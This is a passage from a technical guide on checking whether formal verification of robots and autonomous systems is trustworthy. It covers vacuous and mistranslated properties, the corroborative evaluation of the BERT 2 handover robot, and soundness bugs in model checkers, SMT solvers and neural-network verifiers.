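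The later work uses exactly the same formula for two more rules as for the head-on rule. One requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and the other forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. The model checker therefore proved only one property for the three verified rules.

Some of the other formulas are stronger than their rules. One rule bars an aircraft from setting off for certain destinations if it has no radio contact with them and the forecast there is for poor visibility or low cloud. Under the formula, an agent that believes these conditions hold must stay on the ramp forever. An aircraft that waited an hour for fog to clear and then left would violate it.

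Other formulas are weaker than the requirements they express. The rule that the commander "must pay attention to instructions from air traffic control" became G F polled, which means that the agent checks for messages infinitely often. An agent that checked once a day would satisfy this, even if it ignored every message. Another formula is meant to make the agent pursue its mission until the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues call it strict because the agent is never allowed to give up permanently. But the formula begins with F, so the rest of it needs to hold only from some moment onwards, and an agent that forgot its mission for an hour and then resumed it would pass.

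This shows that a phrase like "verified against the Rules of the Air" can't be taken literally, and that anyone judging such a result should read the formulas. The aircraft's software may still have been safe.

### Can the formula be true, and can it be false?

Engineers can find some mistakes in a property before they build a model. A formula that is true of every possible run doesn't constrain the robot, and no robot can satisfy one that is true of no run. *LTL Satisfiability Checking* recommends testing for both problems by checking that at least one run satisfies the formula and at least one satisfies its negation.

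Rozier and Vardi, in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking*, explain how to do this with an ordinary model checker. The engineer builds a *universal model*, in which every variable may take any of its values at every step, so that every possible run occurs. Then the engineer asks two questions:

1. Does the universal model satisfy "not f"? The answer should be no, and the counterexample is a run on which the formula f is true.
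2. Does it satisfy f? The answer should again be no, this time with a run on which f is false.

Suppose an engineer mistypes the definition of "stopped" as speed ≥ 0 instead of speed = 0. Speed is never negative, so the robot's formula is now true of every run. The engineer can find the error by asking the second question.

The test is worse at catching the opposite mistake. Rozier and Vardi discuss a formula of the same form, "always, if b₁ then eventually b₂". Even if b₂ is a contradiction, the formula is satisfied on any run where b₁ never happens, although they write that it cannot be. If the engineer defines "stopped" as speed < 0, the robot's formula is equivalent to "the robot never detects anyone", which is true of some runs and false of others, so it passes both tests.

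A formula can also pass both tests while meaning the reverse of what its writer intended. The earlier aircraft paper prints one version of its clearance rule with a stray "not", so an agent that believes it is taxiing must *not* believe it has permission. This is almost certainly a misprint, since two other versions in the paper are right. A model checker would reject the misprinted rule for any agent that taxis with permission, and somebody would notice the error, but the rule would pass for an agent that never taxis.

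The requirements must also be satisfiable together, and engineers need to check this again as they add and revise requirements. In the worst case, checking satisfiability is as hard as model checking. Rozier and Vardi built 30 variants of the satisfiability check, found that none was fastest on every formula, and wrote a tool that runs several at once and stops when one finishes.

### A pass with nothing tested

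A formula passes *vacuously* if some part of it makes no difference to the result, meaning that the model would still pass whatever an engineer wrote in that part's place. A condition that never arises is the commonest example. Nobody needs to try every replacement. If the part occurs only once, it is enough to replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and run the checker again. The robot's formula has two parts worth testing:

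- Replace "F stopped" with "false". The formula becomes G not detected. If the model still passes, the robot never detects anyone.
- Replace "detected" with "true". The formula becomes G F stopped. If the model still passes, the robot keeps coming to a stop whether or not it has seen anyone.

The delivery robot's model fails the new formula in the first case, as it should, and the counterexample is a run in which the robot detects someone. In the second case, the model still passes. Every run in the model contains a person and ends with the robot stopped permanently, so a robot that had no sensor and always braked after half a second would also satisfy the original formula. To test whether the robot stops *because* it has seen someone, the engineers would have to add runs with an empty corridor and require the robot to keep moving in them.

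The procedure needs at most about one extra check for each part of the formula. It becomes harder when the same part appears several times.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM, who developed vacuity checking in the late 1990s, reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. They found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the environment model. This was one company's experience with circuits, so the rate may be quite different for robots. Vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

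Later experience was more mixed. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that they may wait a long time for a warning that does not interest them. The delivery robot's main safety property, P, has a harmless vacuous pass. P requires that the gap is never zero while the speed is above zero. If we replace "speed > 0" with "true", P becomes "the gap is never zero", which also passes because the robot stops at least a metre short. A tool would report that P passed vacuously, although the robot has just done better than P requires. A warning about a condition that never arises deserves much more attention than one like this.

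Engineers can check a set of requirements for vacuity before they have a model, using the approach developed in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*. Suppose another requirement says that the robot must keep returning to its charger and stopping there. Then G F stopped already follows, and the requirement about detecting people adds nothing. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a test for this: a requirement is redundant if no run satisfies all the others and violates it. The warning is useful here because whoever wrote the requirement about detecting people surely wanted the robot to do more than stop at its charger.

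### Would the property notice a fault?

A property that passes both kinds of test may still be too weak to catch the errors that matter. Engineers can test for this with *mutation*, in which they deliberately put a fault into the model and check whether the verifier then reports that the property fails.

The table applies this to four properties of the delivery robot. The second uses the operator U ("until"), where p U q means that q eventually becomes true and p stays true until then. The property therefore requires the gap to stay above zero until the robot has stopped. The model lets the robot keep braking after contact.

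| Version of the robot | G (detected ⇒ F stopped) | G (detected ⇒ (gap > 0 U stopped)) | P | F moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brakes at only 0.8 m/s² | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sensor never reports anyone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot never sets off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The formula that opened this section misses all three faults. The "until" version catches the weak brakes but not the blind sensor, because it still applies only after a detection, like the aircraft's head-on formula. P catches both because it refers to the actual gap rather than to what the robot has detected. All three formulas accept a robot that never moves, so the set needs at least one property that requires the robot to do something.

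The earlier aircraft study included a small mutation test. Its agent normally puts avoiding collisions ahead of navigation. The researchers removed that priority, so the agent began turning right to avoid an aircraft and then turned left to follow its route. The model checker found the fault when it checked the head-on rule. The later formula would probably have missed the fault, because an agent that entered the avoidance phase and then turned left would still satisfy the formula.

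*Coverage* applies the same idea to a whole program. A piece of the program is covered if some change to it could make verification fail. If no change could, the properties don't constrain that piece. Rerunning the verifier after every possible change takes a long time, but Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, get much the same information from a single proof. They attach a label to each statement and each part of the specification. When the solver finishes, it lists the labels it used in the proof, and any item whose label is missing is uncovered.

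An uncovered assumption is unnecessary, an uncovered statement is either unreachable or unconstrained, and an uncovered goal has a vacuous proof. Tomb and Joshi, who work at Amazon, built this coverage check into Dafny, the verifier that IronFleet's developers used.

One example is a search function whose specification promises to return a position strictly between two given positions. A caller passes it positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the promise is contradictory, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Dafny therefore proves that a list containing only 42 and 43 also contains 45, and by default it gives no warning. In another example, Dafny proves that a binary search never reads outside its list. The proof succeeds whatever answer the search returns, because no property specifies what the answer should be. The coverage check flags the lines that return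 the answer.

The solver sometimes lists labels it did not need, so the method can miss a gap. Coverage also can't detect missing code. If the robot's program has no instruction for handling a sensor failure, there is no line to report as uncovered.

### Gaps and conflicts

Requirements that are sensible individually can conflict. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, but if another aircraft approaches head-on, it must turn right. Webster and colleagues chose these rules partly because they conflict. To resolve the conflict, they made the left-turn formula apply only when nothing is approaching, an exception that does not appear in the rule as they quote it.

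If they had left out the exception, testing whether the formulas are satisfiable together would not have revealed the problem. The solver only has to find one run on which both are true, and that can be a run on which no aircraft ever approaches near an aerodrome. A test for *realizability* would reveal the problem, because it checks whether some system could satisfy all the requirements whatever its surroundings do. No system could satisfy them all, because an oncoming aircraft can appear just as the navigation software requests a turn. Rozier and Vardi describe this test as stronger but say it takes a great deal of computation, so it is most practical for small groups of requirements that share a trigger.

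Rules written for people also have unwritten exceptions. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is about to turn to its own left, and a pilot who obeyed the rule and turned right would fly into its path. When the researchers programmed their agent to turn left in this case, it no longer satisfied the head-on formula. They replaced the formula with three, for an oncoming aircraft that intends to go left, one that intends to go right, and one whose intentions are unknown. If the model checker had rejected the agent for violating the original formula, the error would have been in the formula rather than the agent.

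Nobody has a test for whether a set of requirements is complete, so gaps can survive. For example, three properties require the aircraft's agent to hold a belief about its fuel level before it taxis, cruises or approaches to land, but an out-of-date belief satisfies them too. Webster and colleagues found the bug that left the agent believing two different fuel levels only because they had also required it to delete old readings eventually. That requirement came from thinking about how the program handles its beliefs, and nothing like it appears in the Rules of the Air.

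Structured requirements tools reduce some of these mistakes. In NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), users write each requirement in a restricted form of English, with separate fields for when it applies, what triggers it, which component must act, how soon, and what must then be true. A requirement for the delivery robot might be "Whenever personDetected the robot shall within 1 second satisfy stopped". FRET translates this into temporal logic, illustrates its meaning with diagrams and example runs, and can check a set of requirements for realizability. The engineers of the debris-grasping system that Farrell and colleagues describe used FRET to write their requirements, including those for choosing where and how hard to grip.

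The timing field is probably the most useful part, because it prompts the author to specify when the robot must stop, which the original rule left open. If the author skips the field, however, FRET assumes "eventually". The field also can't reveal that a deadline is the wrong requirement. When a corner hides the person until the last 1.5 m, the robot still stops within a second of detecting them, but on some runs it hits them before it stops.

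### Requirements with no formula

Every formula so far has treated "detected" as a variable that some other software sets. That software should set it when a person is there. To write this requirement as a formula, someone would have to define which patterns of pixels or laser echoes show a person. Nobody knows how to do this, which is why engineers train neural networks to detect people instead. Farrell and colleagues list even "avoid collisions with pedestrians" among the properties that are hard to define for systems that learn, and they call for new specification languages for perception.

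Verifiers for neural networks usually prove something else, called *local robustness*. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A network N is locally robust at an input x if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with dist(x′, x) ≤ ε.

Here dist measures how far apart two inputs are, and ε is a small limit the user chooses. For a camera image, the property might be that changing each pixel by up to 3% of its range never changes the network's answer.

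Local robustness is a precise and useful property, but proving it does not show that a network recognises people. It covers only one image and its near neighbours, so the proof guarantees nothing about the next image the camera takes. Swapping a light coat for a dark one changes many pixels by far more than 3%. The definition also does not require the network's answer to be correct. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a bollard, and does so for every similar image, is locally robust at that image.

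Local robustness can also be too strict. Afzal and colleagues ran a leading verifier on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. In some of the violations it reported, the altered image did resemble the network's new answer, such as a 0 that now looked like a 6. For the two networks they checked by hand, their counts imply that 79 of 695 violations for digits were of this kind (about 11%, though the paper gives 12.9%), as were 35 of 615 for photographs (about 6%). They then accepted any answer that enough of nine other classifiers had given for the original image. This cut the share for digits to about 3%, but it defines correctness as agreement with other networks, which may make the same mistakes.

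Another option is to specify perception as a rate. The earlier aircraft study modelled a sensor that recognises an oncoming aircraft 95% of the time. The researchers then calculated that in 87% of runs the agent meets the requirement that it always takes avoiding action when something approaches. This figure is lower presumably because a flight with several encounters fails if the sensor misses any one of them. A rate for single detections is therefore not enough, and the rate for the property that people care about has to be calculated from it.

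The same applies to requirements on a whole system. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Engineers normally break such a target down into reliability figures for sensors, actuators and control software, and someone then has to show that meeting those figures meets the target. Leahy and colleagues want research on how to verify that step for autonomous systems. They also see no easy way to specify the "reasonable" behaviour that we expect of human drivers but never define.

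### Formulas written by language models

Language models can now turn plain-language requirements into formulas in seconds, which removes much of the labour, but a formula that reads well can easily be wrong. On Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks for the theorem prover Lean, the best general-purpose model tested wrote specifications that were neither too strong nor too weak only about half the time. Those specifications describe the inputs and outputs of short programs, so the figure does not apply directly to temporal logic, and models have become much better since.

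Recent tools therefore combine a language model with the older checks. *LTLGuard* (2026) has small language models write temporal formulas and passes them to a satisfiability solver. If the formulas contradict each other, the solver returns a small contradictory subset, which the tool can use to improve the translation. Otherwise, the solver returns a run that satisfies all the formulas. *LASA* (2025), which generates security properties for computer chips, adds a vacuity check.

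These checks catch formulas that are contradictory or trivially true, but a consistent formula with the wrong meaning can pass them. A language model asked to formalise the delivery robot's rule could reasonably answer G (detected ⇒ F stopped), since that matches the English sentence. Both the formula and its negation are satisfiable, and the formula would also pass a vacuity check if the empty-corridor runs were added to the system model.

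It can help to have a person judge whether the run that the solver returns is acceptable. But if the query is for any satisfying run, the solver may return one in which the robot never meets anybody, and the reader learns very little from it. It is better to search for a run that satisfies the formula and also contains something bad, such as a collision. For this formula the solver would find one immediately, and a person who knows nothing about temporal logic could see that the rule needs rewriting.

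The same problem is spreading beyond model checking. AI agents that write software often work until a hand-written gate, such as a set of tests, reports success. *Bounded Loops* observes that such a gate, like a temporal formula, can pass because it never exercised anything, and that no automatic vacuity check exists for these gates. Someone can still test a gate before relying on it by planting a fault in the program and checking whether the gate reports a failure.

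## Comparing a proof with simulation and experiment: a robot that hands over objects

Checking a model or a property on its own finds only the errors that somebody thinks to look for. Engineers who haven't considered that the robot might drop an object won't ask whether the model allows for it. They can also find wrong inputs by answering the same question with several methods and comparing the results. If a model checker, a simulator and a set of physical trials give different success rates for the same robot, at least one of them has a wrong input, and the differences help engineers locate it.

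Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, call this *corroborative verification and validation*. They tried it on BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that hands objects to people. The task is simple, but they reported every intermediate result, including the wrong ones, so we can see which change altered the result. Webster, Dixon and Fisher (2018) released the formal model's code, and Western, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019) released the recordings of the simulations and trials.

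### The first model

BERT 2 is meant to help a person assemble a table. It picks up an object, such as a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person looks at the object, takes hold of it and pulls gently. The robot uses its sensors to check whether the person is looking at the object (gaze), has a hand on it (location) and is taking its weight (pressure). It lets go only if all three checks pass.

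The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, which the researchers thought a factory might need. They also set a looser target of 60% for a research laboratory. They compared the methods on this requirement because two methods can both produce a yes to the same question even when their underlying numbers differ widely.

The formal model was about 300 lines long and written for PRISM, a model checker that can calculate the probability that a property holds. The researchers had no data on the sensors, so they assumed that each was right 95% of the time. The person in the model never loses interest and always looks, holds and pulls correctly. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%, so the model easily met the requirement.

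The 99.9995% figure should have looked odd, because three sensors that are each wrong one time in twenty are all right together only 86% of the time (0.95³). The figure was so high because the robot in the model could keep taking readings until all three sensors reported yes or 100 seconds had passed. If each round of readings is independent of the last, six bad rounds in a row happen only about eight times in a million.

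### Simulation, then trials

The simulator ran the robot's real control code with simulated physics and a simulated person. In some early runs, the object fell out of the robot's hand, a possibility nobody had considered. The formal model left it out. The simulator's test for success would not have counted an early drop as a failure either, because the test began only after the sensors had reported yes. The researchers rewrote the test to begin when the robot grasps the object. After that, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded.

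The simulator was also wrong. The researchers had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, while the simulated robot had dropped it 20 times. Some of the simulator's physical properties were still set to default values.

Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The researchers went through the videos and sensor logs to find the cause of each failure. They used what they learned to tune the simulator and ran it another 500 times.

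| | First model | First simulation | Trials | Tuned simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drops the object | Left out | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 8 of 499 |
| Pressure sensor misses the pull | 5% of readings | None | 7 of 98 | 32 of 491 |
| Location sensor misses the hand | 5% of readings | None | 3 of 98 | 21 of 491 |
| Gaze sensor misses the look | 5% of readings | None | 0 of 98 | 0 of 491 |
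| Control program crashes | Left out | None | 0 of 100 | 1 of 500 |
| Handover succeeds | 99.9995% | 80% | 88% | 87.8% |

The first simulation's 80% is much closer to the trial result than the model's figure is, but mostly by luck. All 20 of the simulation's failures were drops, compared with two of the 12 in the trials. A comparison of methods should therefore include the causes of failure as well as the totals.

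The crash occurred when the control program could not connect to the software that plans the arm's movements and had no instructions for handling the failure. A fault that occurs once in 500 runs has an 82% chance of staying hidden in 100 trials, so the larger number of simulations was useful. The load on the simulating computer might have caused the crash, but the researchers cautiously assumed that it could also happen on the real robot.

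### Why the measured error rates changed nothing

Webster and colleagues first tried to correct the formal model by replacing the guessed sensor error rates with measured ones, but this made almost no difference.

| Version of the PRISM model | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor error rates | 99.99948% |
| Measured sensor error rates | 99.99954% |
| One reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
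| Robot can also drop the object | 88.2% |
| Planning software can also fail | 88.0% |

In the trials, the pressure sensor missed the pull in 7.1% of *handovers*. The model used this figure as the chance that a single *reading* was wrong, then let the sensor take another reading. In every handover where the sensor missed the pull, the person had pulled more gently than usual. That cause tended to last, so another reading would probably not have helped much.

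To fix this, the researchers gave each sensor in the model a marker that changes from "not yet read" to "read" when the sensor takes a reading, so each sensor can take only one reading per handover. If a sensor wrongly reports no, the robot can no longer get the three yeses it needs, and the handover fails. The change also reduced the model from 31,120 states to 15,614, so the original problem was not a lack of detail.

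With no retries, the handover succeeds only if four things go right, and PRISM's answer is simply their product:

0.9286 × 0.9694 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The factors are the probabilities that the pressure sensor detects the pull, that the location sensor detects the hand, that the robot keeps its grip, and that the planning software works. The gaze sensor made no errors in the trials, so its factor is 1. The verdict on the 95% requirement changed from met to not met, but the 60% requirement was still met.

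Correcting a model's parameters cannot repair a wrong structure. With the measured rates, the old structure still gives the wrong verdict. The corrected structure gives the right one even with the original guess of 95% per sensor, because the result is 86% before any drops or crashes are counted. Varying the parameters would not have exposed the problem. In the rough calculation with six rounds, sensors that are wrong one time in ten still give a success rate above 99.9%, and an engineer could easily conclude from this that the result is robust.

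### How much the agreement is worth

The final figures were 88.0% for the model, 87.8% for the simulator and 88.0% for the trials. Webster and colleagues argue that this agreement gives more confidence in the trial result, but it adds very little because they had fitted both the model and the simulator to the trials.

Three of the four factors in the product (91 of 98, 95 of 98 and 98 of 100) are calculated from the trial data. If only 70 handovers had succeeded, the same procedure would have produced a model with a success rate of about 70%. The researchers tuned the simulator more loosely. For example, they lowered the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error, until the pressure sensor failed about as often as in the trials. They acknowledge that the match in the overall rate makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is, since its rates for individual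 failures are further off.

The earlier disagreements were more informative because they exposed the missing drops, the faulty test for success, the unrealistic physics and the unlimited retries. The fitted model is also useful for questions that the trials did not answer. For example, it predicts that a perfect pressure sensor would raise the success rate only to 94.8%, just short of the requirement. The researchers could test the model by improving the sensor and running new trials without adjusting the model first.

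The trial result is itself uncertain. A common way to express this is the Wilson score interval, which *DynamicManip* (2026) uses for robot tests of the same size. With success rate p in n trials, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 88 successes in 100, this gives an interval of roughly 80% to 93%, which excludes the required 95%. If the true rate were 95%, the chance of 12 or more failures would be about 0.4%. The model's 88.0% inherits at least the uncertainty in this interval, even though PRISM prints it to 16 decimal places.

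The formula assumes 100 independent trials, but these were ten people with ten attempts each. Two people had seven of the 12 failures, and four had none. Treating each person as a single observation gives a rough interval of 78% to 98%, which includes 95%. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of robotics experience or the order of the attempts, but neither check rules out that some people pull more gently than others. The ten volunteers fell short of 95%. A larger group of similar people probably would too, but the evidence for that is weaker than the first interval suggests.

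Other kinds of people might do worse than the ten volunteers, eight of whom worked or studied in robotics. All ten had clear instructions, wanted the handover to succeed, and practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. They needed 48 practice runs in total, and given the stopping rule, between 7 and 18 of these must have failed. The success rate during practice was therefore between 63% and 85%, which hints at how beginners might do. Webster and colleagues claim 88% only for a "typical use case" with a trained and willing person.

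It is possible to use an imperfect simulator without tuning it to match the trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some test cases both physically and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. In its simplest form, their estimate of real performance is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired cases.

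The correction removes the simulator's bias, and the method gives a valid confidence interval even if the simulator is poor, although a poor simulator doesn't make the interval narrower. In tests of a robot arm that picks up objects, the method reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20–25% when paired simulated and physical results were moderately correlated, and did not reduce it when the correlation was close to zero. For BERT 2, the saving would depend on the simulator failing on the same handovers as the real robot, and a simulator that matches the trials on average may not do this. The method also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the conditions that matter, so it would not correct for the choice of volunteers.

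Agreement on a yes or no is even weaker evidence. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the corroborative approach to five robots that move items around a mock cloakroom and must never enter a zone in front of the fire exit. Formal models, two simulators and five physical trials all showed that the robots break this rule. Over 200 seconds, there was a robot in the zone for an average of 73 seconds in the physical trials, compared with 46 in the more detailed simulator. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds in the physical trials, compared with 11 in the simulator. If the rule had allowed a robot in the zone for up to a minute, the simulator's average would have been acceptable and the real robots' would not. The researchers built the formal models from the simulators' data, so the results from the models and simulators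 were almost certain to match.

### The other requirements

Webster and colleagues checked seven more requirements but did not resolve the disagreements. For each requirement, the table gives the share of the runs testing it that passed, and the probability that it holds, as calculated with PRISM.

| Requirement | Trials | Tuned simulation | PRISM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. If the person is not ready, do not hand over | Never tested | 53 of 53 | 100% |
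| 3. If the person is ready, hand over | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| 4. Always decide within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 100% |
| 5. Always time out, release or decide not to release | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
| 6. Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not expressible |
| 7. Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not expressible |
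| 8. Within 10 cm of the person, move the hand slower than 250 mm/s | 90 of 90 | Never tested | Not expressible |

The disagreements in the table point to errors in translating the requirements. On requirement 3, the simulator's test treated "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready", so a handover in which the sensor missed the pull didn't count against the robot. On requirement 4, the formula for PRISM applies only once all three sensors have reported yes. The planning software fails before that point, so the formula holds even when the robot crashes without making a decision.

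The PRISM model contains no speeds or distances, so the researchers could not express requirements 6 to 8 in it, which most directly protect the person from injury. The robot broke one of these requirements in 20 of 98 trials by exceeding the speed limit as it reset itself at the start. (The paper's text reverses the numbers in its table and reports 78 violations, and Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) repeat the error in the journal version.) The researchers recommended adding a speed limit for the reset. The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, so the simulation did not test requirement 8, although the volunteers often came that close.

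Requirement 2 is the most worrying, because nothing in its row looks wrong. The volunteers in the trials were always ready, so the researchers could not measure how often the sensors report an unready person as ready, and they set that rate to zero in the PRISM model. The person in the model is also always ready when the robot checks, as was the simulated person in all 500 runs. The simulator's test again judged readiness by the sensors' reports, so the 53 runs it counted as "not ready" appear to be the 32 in which the pressure sensor missed the pull and the 21 in which the location sensor missed the hand. All three methods would give the same results even if BERT 2's sensors regularly mistook a distracted person for a ready one and the robot dropped a table leg on their foot. To find out whether this happens, the researchers would need trials in which volunteers deliberately look away or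 keep their hands off the object.

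## Checking the verifier

On the wet floor, the delivery robot needs up to 3.5 m to stop, 2.5 m of it for braking, and the person comes into view at 3 m, so the correct answer is no. Suppose the model checker stores distances as whole metres and drops any fraction. It stores the 2.5 m as 2 m, gets a total of 3 m, and returns yes, because P permits the robot to stop just touching the person. Reviewing the two models and the property would not help the engineers find the error, because all three are correct.

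This verifier is unsound because it answers yes although the property fails in the model. It still gives the right answer for the dry floor, where the braking distance is exactly 1 m. It also passes the test in the assumption register, in which a corner hides the person until the last 1.5 m and the correct answer is no. Exposing the fault would require a test on the wet floor with the person appearing at least 3 m but less than 3.5 m away.

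Real verifiers have given wrong answers for less obvious reasons. The error can be in the method, in the program that implements it, or in the program's arithmetic. Sometimes the verifier correctly analyzes a computation that differs from the one the robot performs.

### A method that fails for some models

Engineers often model machines as *timed automata*, which consist of states, transitions and clocks. The clocks all advance at the same rate, and a transition can test a clock or reset it to zero. A clock can take infinitely many values, so the checker stores bounds instead, such as "clock 2 is between 1 and 3 ahead of clock 1". A loop in the model can increase these bounds forever, so tools make the search end by dropping any bound beyond a limit k, usually the largest number in the model. This seems safe because no condition in the model uses a larger number.

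In 2003 the computer scientist Patricia Bouyer showed that dropping bounds above k isn't always safe. In her example with four clocks, the lead of clock 2 over clock 1 always equals the lead of clock 4 over clock 3. The tool stores this equality only indirectly, through two bounds that fix clock 3's lead over clock 1 and clock 4's lead over clock 2 at the same number. That number grows each time the model goes round a loop. When it passes k, the tool drops both bounds and loses the equality. The tool then wrongly reports that the model can reach a state where one of the two equal leads is above 2 and the other is below 2. Raising k doesn't help, because the loop can run for longer.

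The checkers UPPAAL and KRONOS had both used this method for years. It is correct for models that compare each clock only with fixed numbers, but it can fail when conditions compare clocks with each other. The error makes a checker treat unreachable states as reachable, so it can raise a false alarm about a safety property or wrongly confirm that a robot can reach its charger. It therefore helps to know which kinds of model are covered by the correctness proof of a tool's method.

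### Bugs in the program and in the solver beneath it

A verifier can have programming errors even if its method is correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in Software Model Checkers* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2019) tested three checkers for C programs: CPAchecker, CBMC and SeaHorn. To get test cases with known answers, the researchers ran programs that behave the same way every time and recorded which branches each run reached. They then compared these records with the checkers' results for the same branches. Any disagreement was a bug in the checker. They found 62 bugs, and the tools' developers confirmed 58.

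Many such checkers pass their logical questions to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula about numbers and other data can be true. IronFleet's proofs, for example, rely on the solver Z3. If a solver wrongly finds that no values satisfy the formula for "a collision happens", the checker reports that there is no collision. Winterer, Zhang and Su tested Z3 and another solver, CVC4, for a year by swapping operators in existing formulas, such as > for ≥, and comparing the two solvers' answers. They reported in 2020 that developers had confirmed 819 distinct bugs. Most were crashes and other failures that a user would notice, but 184 were soundness bugs, in which the solver gives a wrong answer.

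These bug counts aren't failure rates, because the tests produce strange formulas that a robot model may never contain, and the developers have fixed most of the bugs. Still, Z3 and CVC4 had these bugs despite having many users and careful developers. An obscure verifier with no reported bugs probably has fewer people looking for them.

### A calculation that stops too soon

Arithmetic is a source of error in probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM, which the handover study used. Suppose that in each 0.1 s tick the robot has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷ of breaking down and 6 × 10⁻⁷ of reaching its scheduled service, and otherwise carries on. On average, it breaks down or reaches service after about 28 hours, and the probability that it breaks down first is 4/(4 + 6), or 40%.

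In a large model there is no such shortcut, so tools commonly use *value iteration*. The tool starts from 0 and repeatedly computes

new value = 4 × 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × old value.

After n rounds, the value is the chance of a breakdown within n ticks, and it climbs towards 40%. The computation usually stops when a round changes the value by less than a tolerance, often one millionth.

The first round changes the value from 0 to 0.0000004, which is below the tolerance, so the tool stops and reports that breakdowns almost never happen. Some tools, including PRISM in its traditional default setting, measure the change as a share of the current value. With this rule, the calculation runs for about 693,000 rounds and stops at a value of 20%. If at most a quarter of robots may break down before their service, the tool reports that the requirement is met. The value can change very little per round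 while it is still far from the correct result.

In 2014, Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege described a repair known as *interval iteration*. The tool runs the same calculation a second time, starting from 1. In this example, the second value is the chance that the robot has not yet reached its service. It falls towards 40%, so the true probability always lies between the two values.

| Rounds | Lower value | Upper value |
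|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000004 | 0.9999994 |
| 693,000 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 million | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 13.8 million | 0.3999996 | 0.4000006 |

The tool stops when the two values are close enough. With a tolerance of one millionth, this takes 20 times as many rounds as the faulty rule did. Answering the question about a quarter of robots takes far fewer, because the lower value passes 25% after about 981,000 rounds and the answer must then be no.

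If the model contains choices, as environment models usually do, the upper value can get stuck wherever the model can loop forever, so the tool has to find those loops and merge their states first. Rounding errors can also push either value slightly past the true value unless the tool rounds the lower value down and the upper value up. Several checkers now offer interval iteration, and a report of a probabilistic result should state whether the tool used it. This error does not affect the handover robot's 88%, which is a product of four numbers and can be checked by hand.

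### Planting counterexamples for network verifiers

Verifiers for neural networks are younger than these tools, and their errors are harder to detect. They usually try to prove local robustness, meaning that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. When one verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, researchers normally have nothing to check the proof against. In the 2023 round of the field's annual competition, the verifier Marabou reported verifying every case in one set of problems. No competitor could refute any of these results, which later turned out to be unsound.

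Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with counterexamples that they had put there themselves. For each case they did the following:

1. They picked a random input with a correct answer, then a second point near the edge of the region of permitted changes.
2. They trained the network to give a wrong answer at the second point, but only by a small margin, since a larger one would make the point easier to find.
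3. At the same time, they attacked the network with other inputs from the region and trained it to answer those correctly.
4. They kept the case only if much stronger attacks failed to find any counterexample.

The hiding matters because most verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof. If the attack finds the counterexample, the part of the program that constructs proofs never runs, so the test doesn't show whether that part is sound. Zhou and colleagues also added an equal number of ordinary cases so that developers couldn't assume every proof was wrong. The 26 networks are small, with 10 to 75 numbers as input and two possible answers, and they contain 206 hidden counterexamples in total.

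Some of the verifiers can split a hard problem into easier ones in two ways, and Zhou and colleagues tested both. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Verifier | Planted cases it could handle | False "verified" answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on the network's internal units | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on the input | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on the network's internal units | 206 | 10 |
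| NeuralSAT, splitting on the input | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

All the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from networks with an averaging layer, which slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both verifiers relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. Marabou's errors involved two other kinds of network. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to an outside optimisation program, but nobody has established the cause.

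The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because a tool that never reached an answer would also score zero. PyRAT did not find any of the planted counterexamples. It failed to reach an answer on them within 100 seconds.

### Networks that are robust by construction

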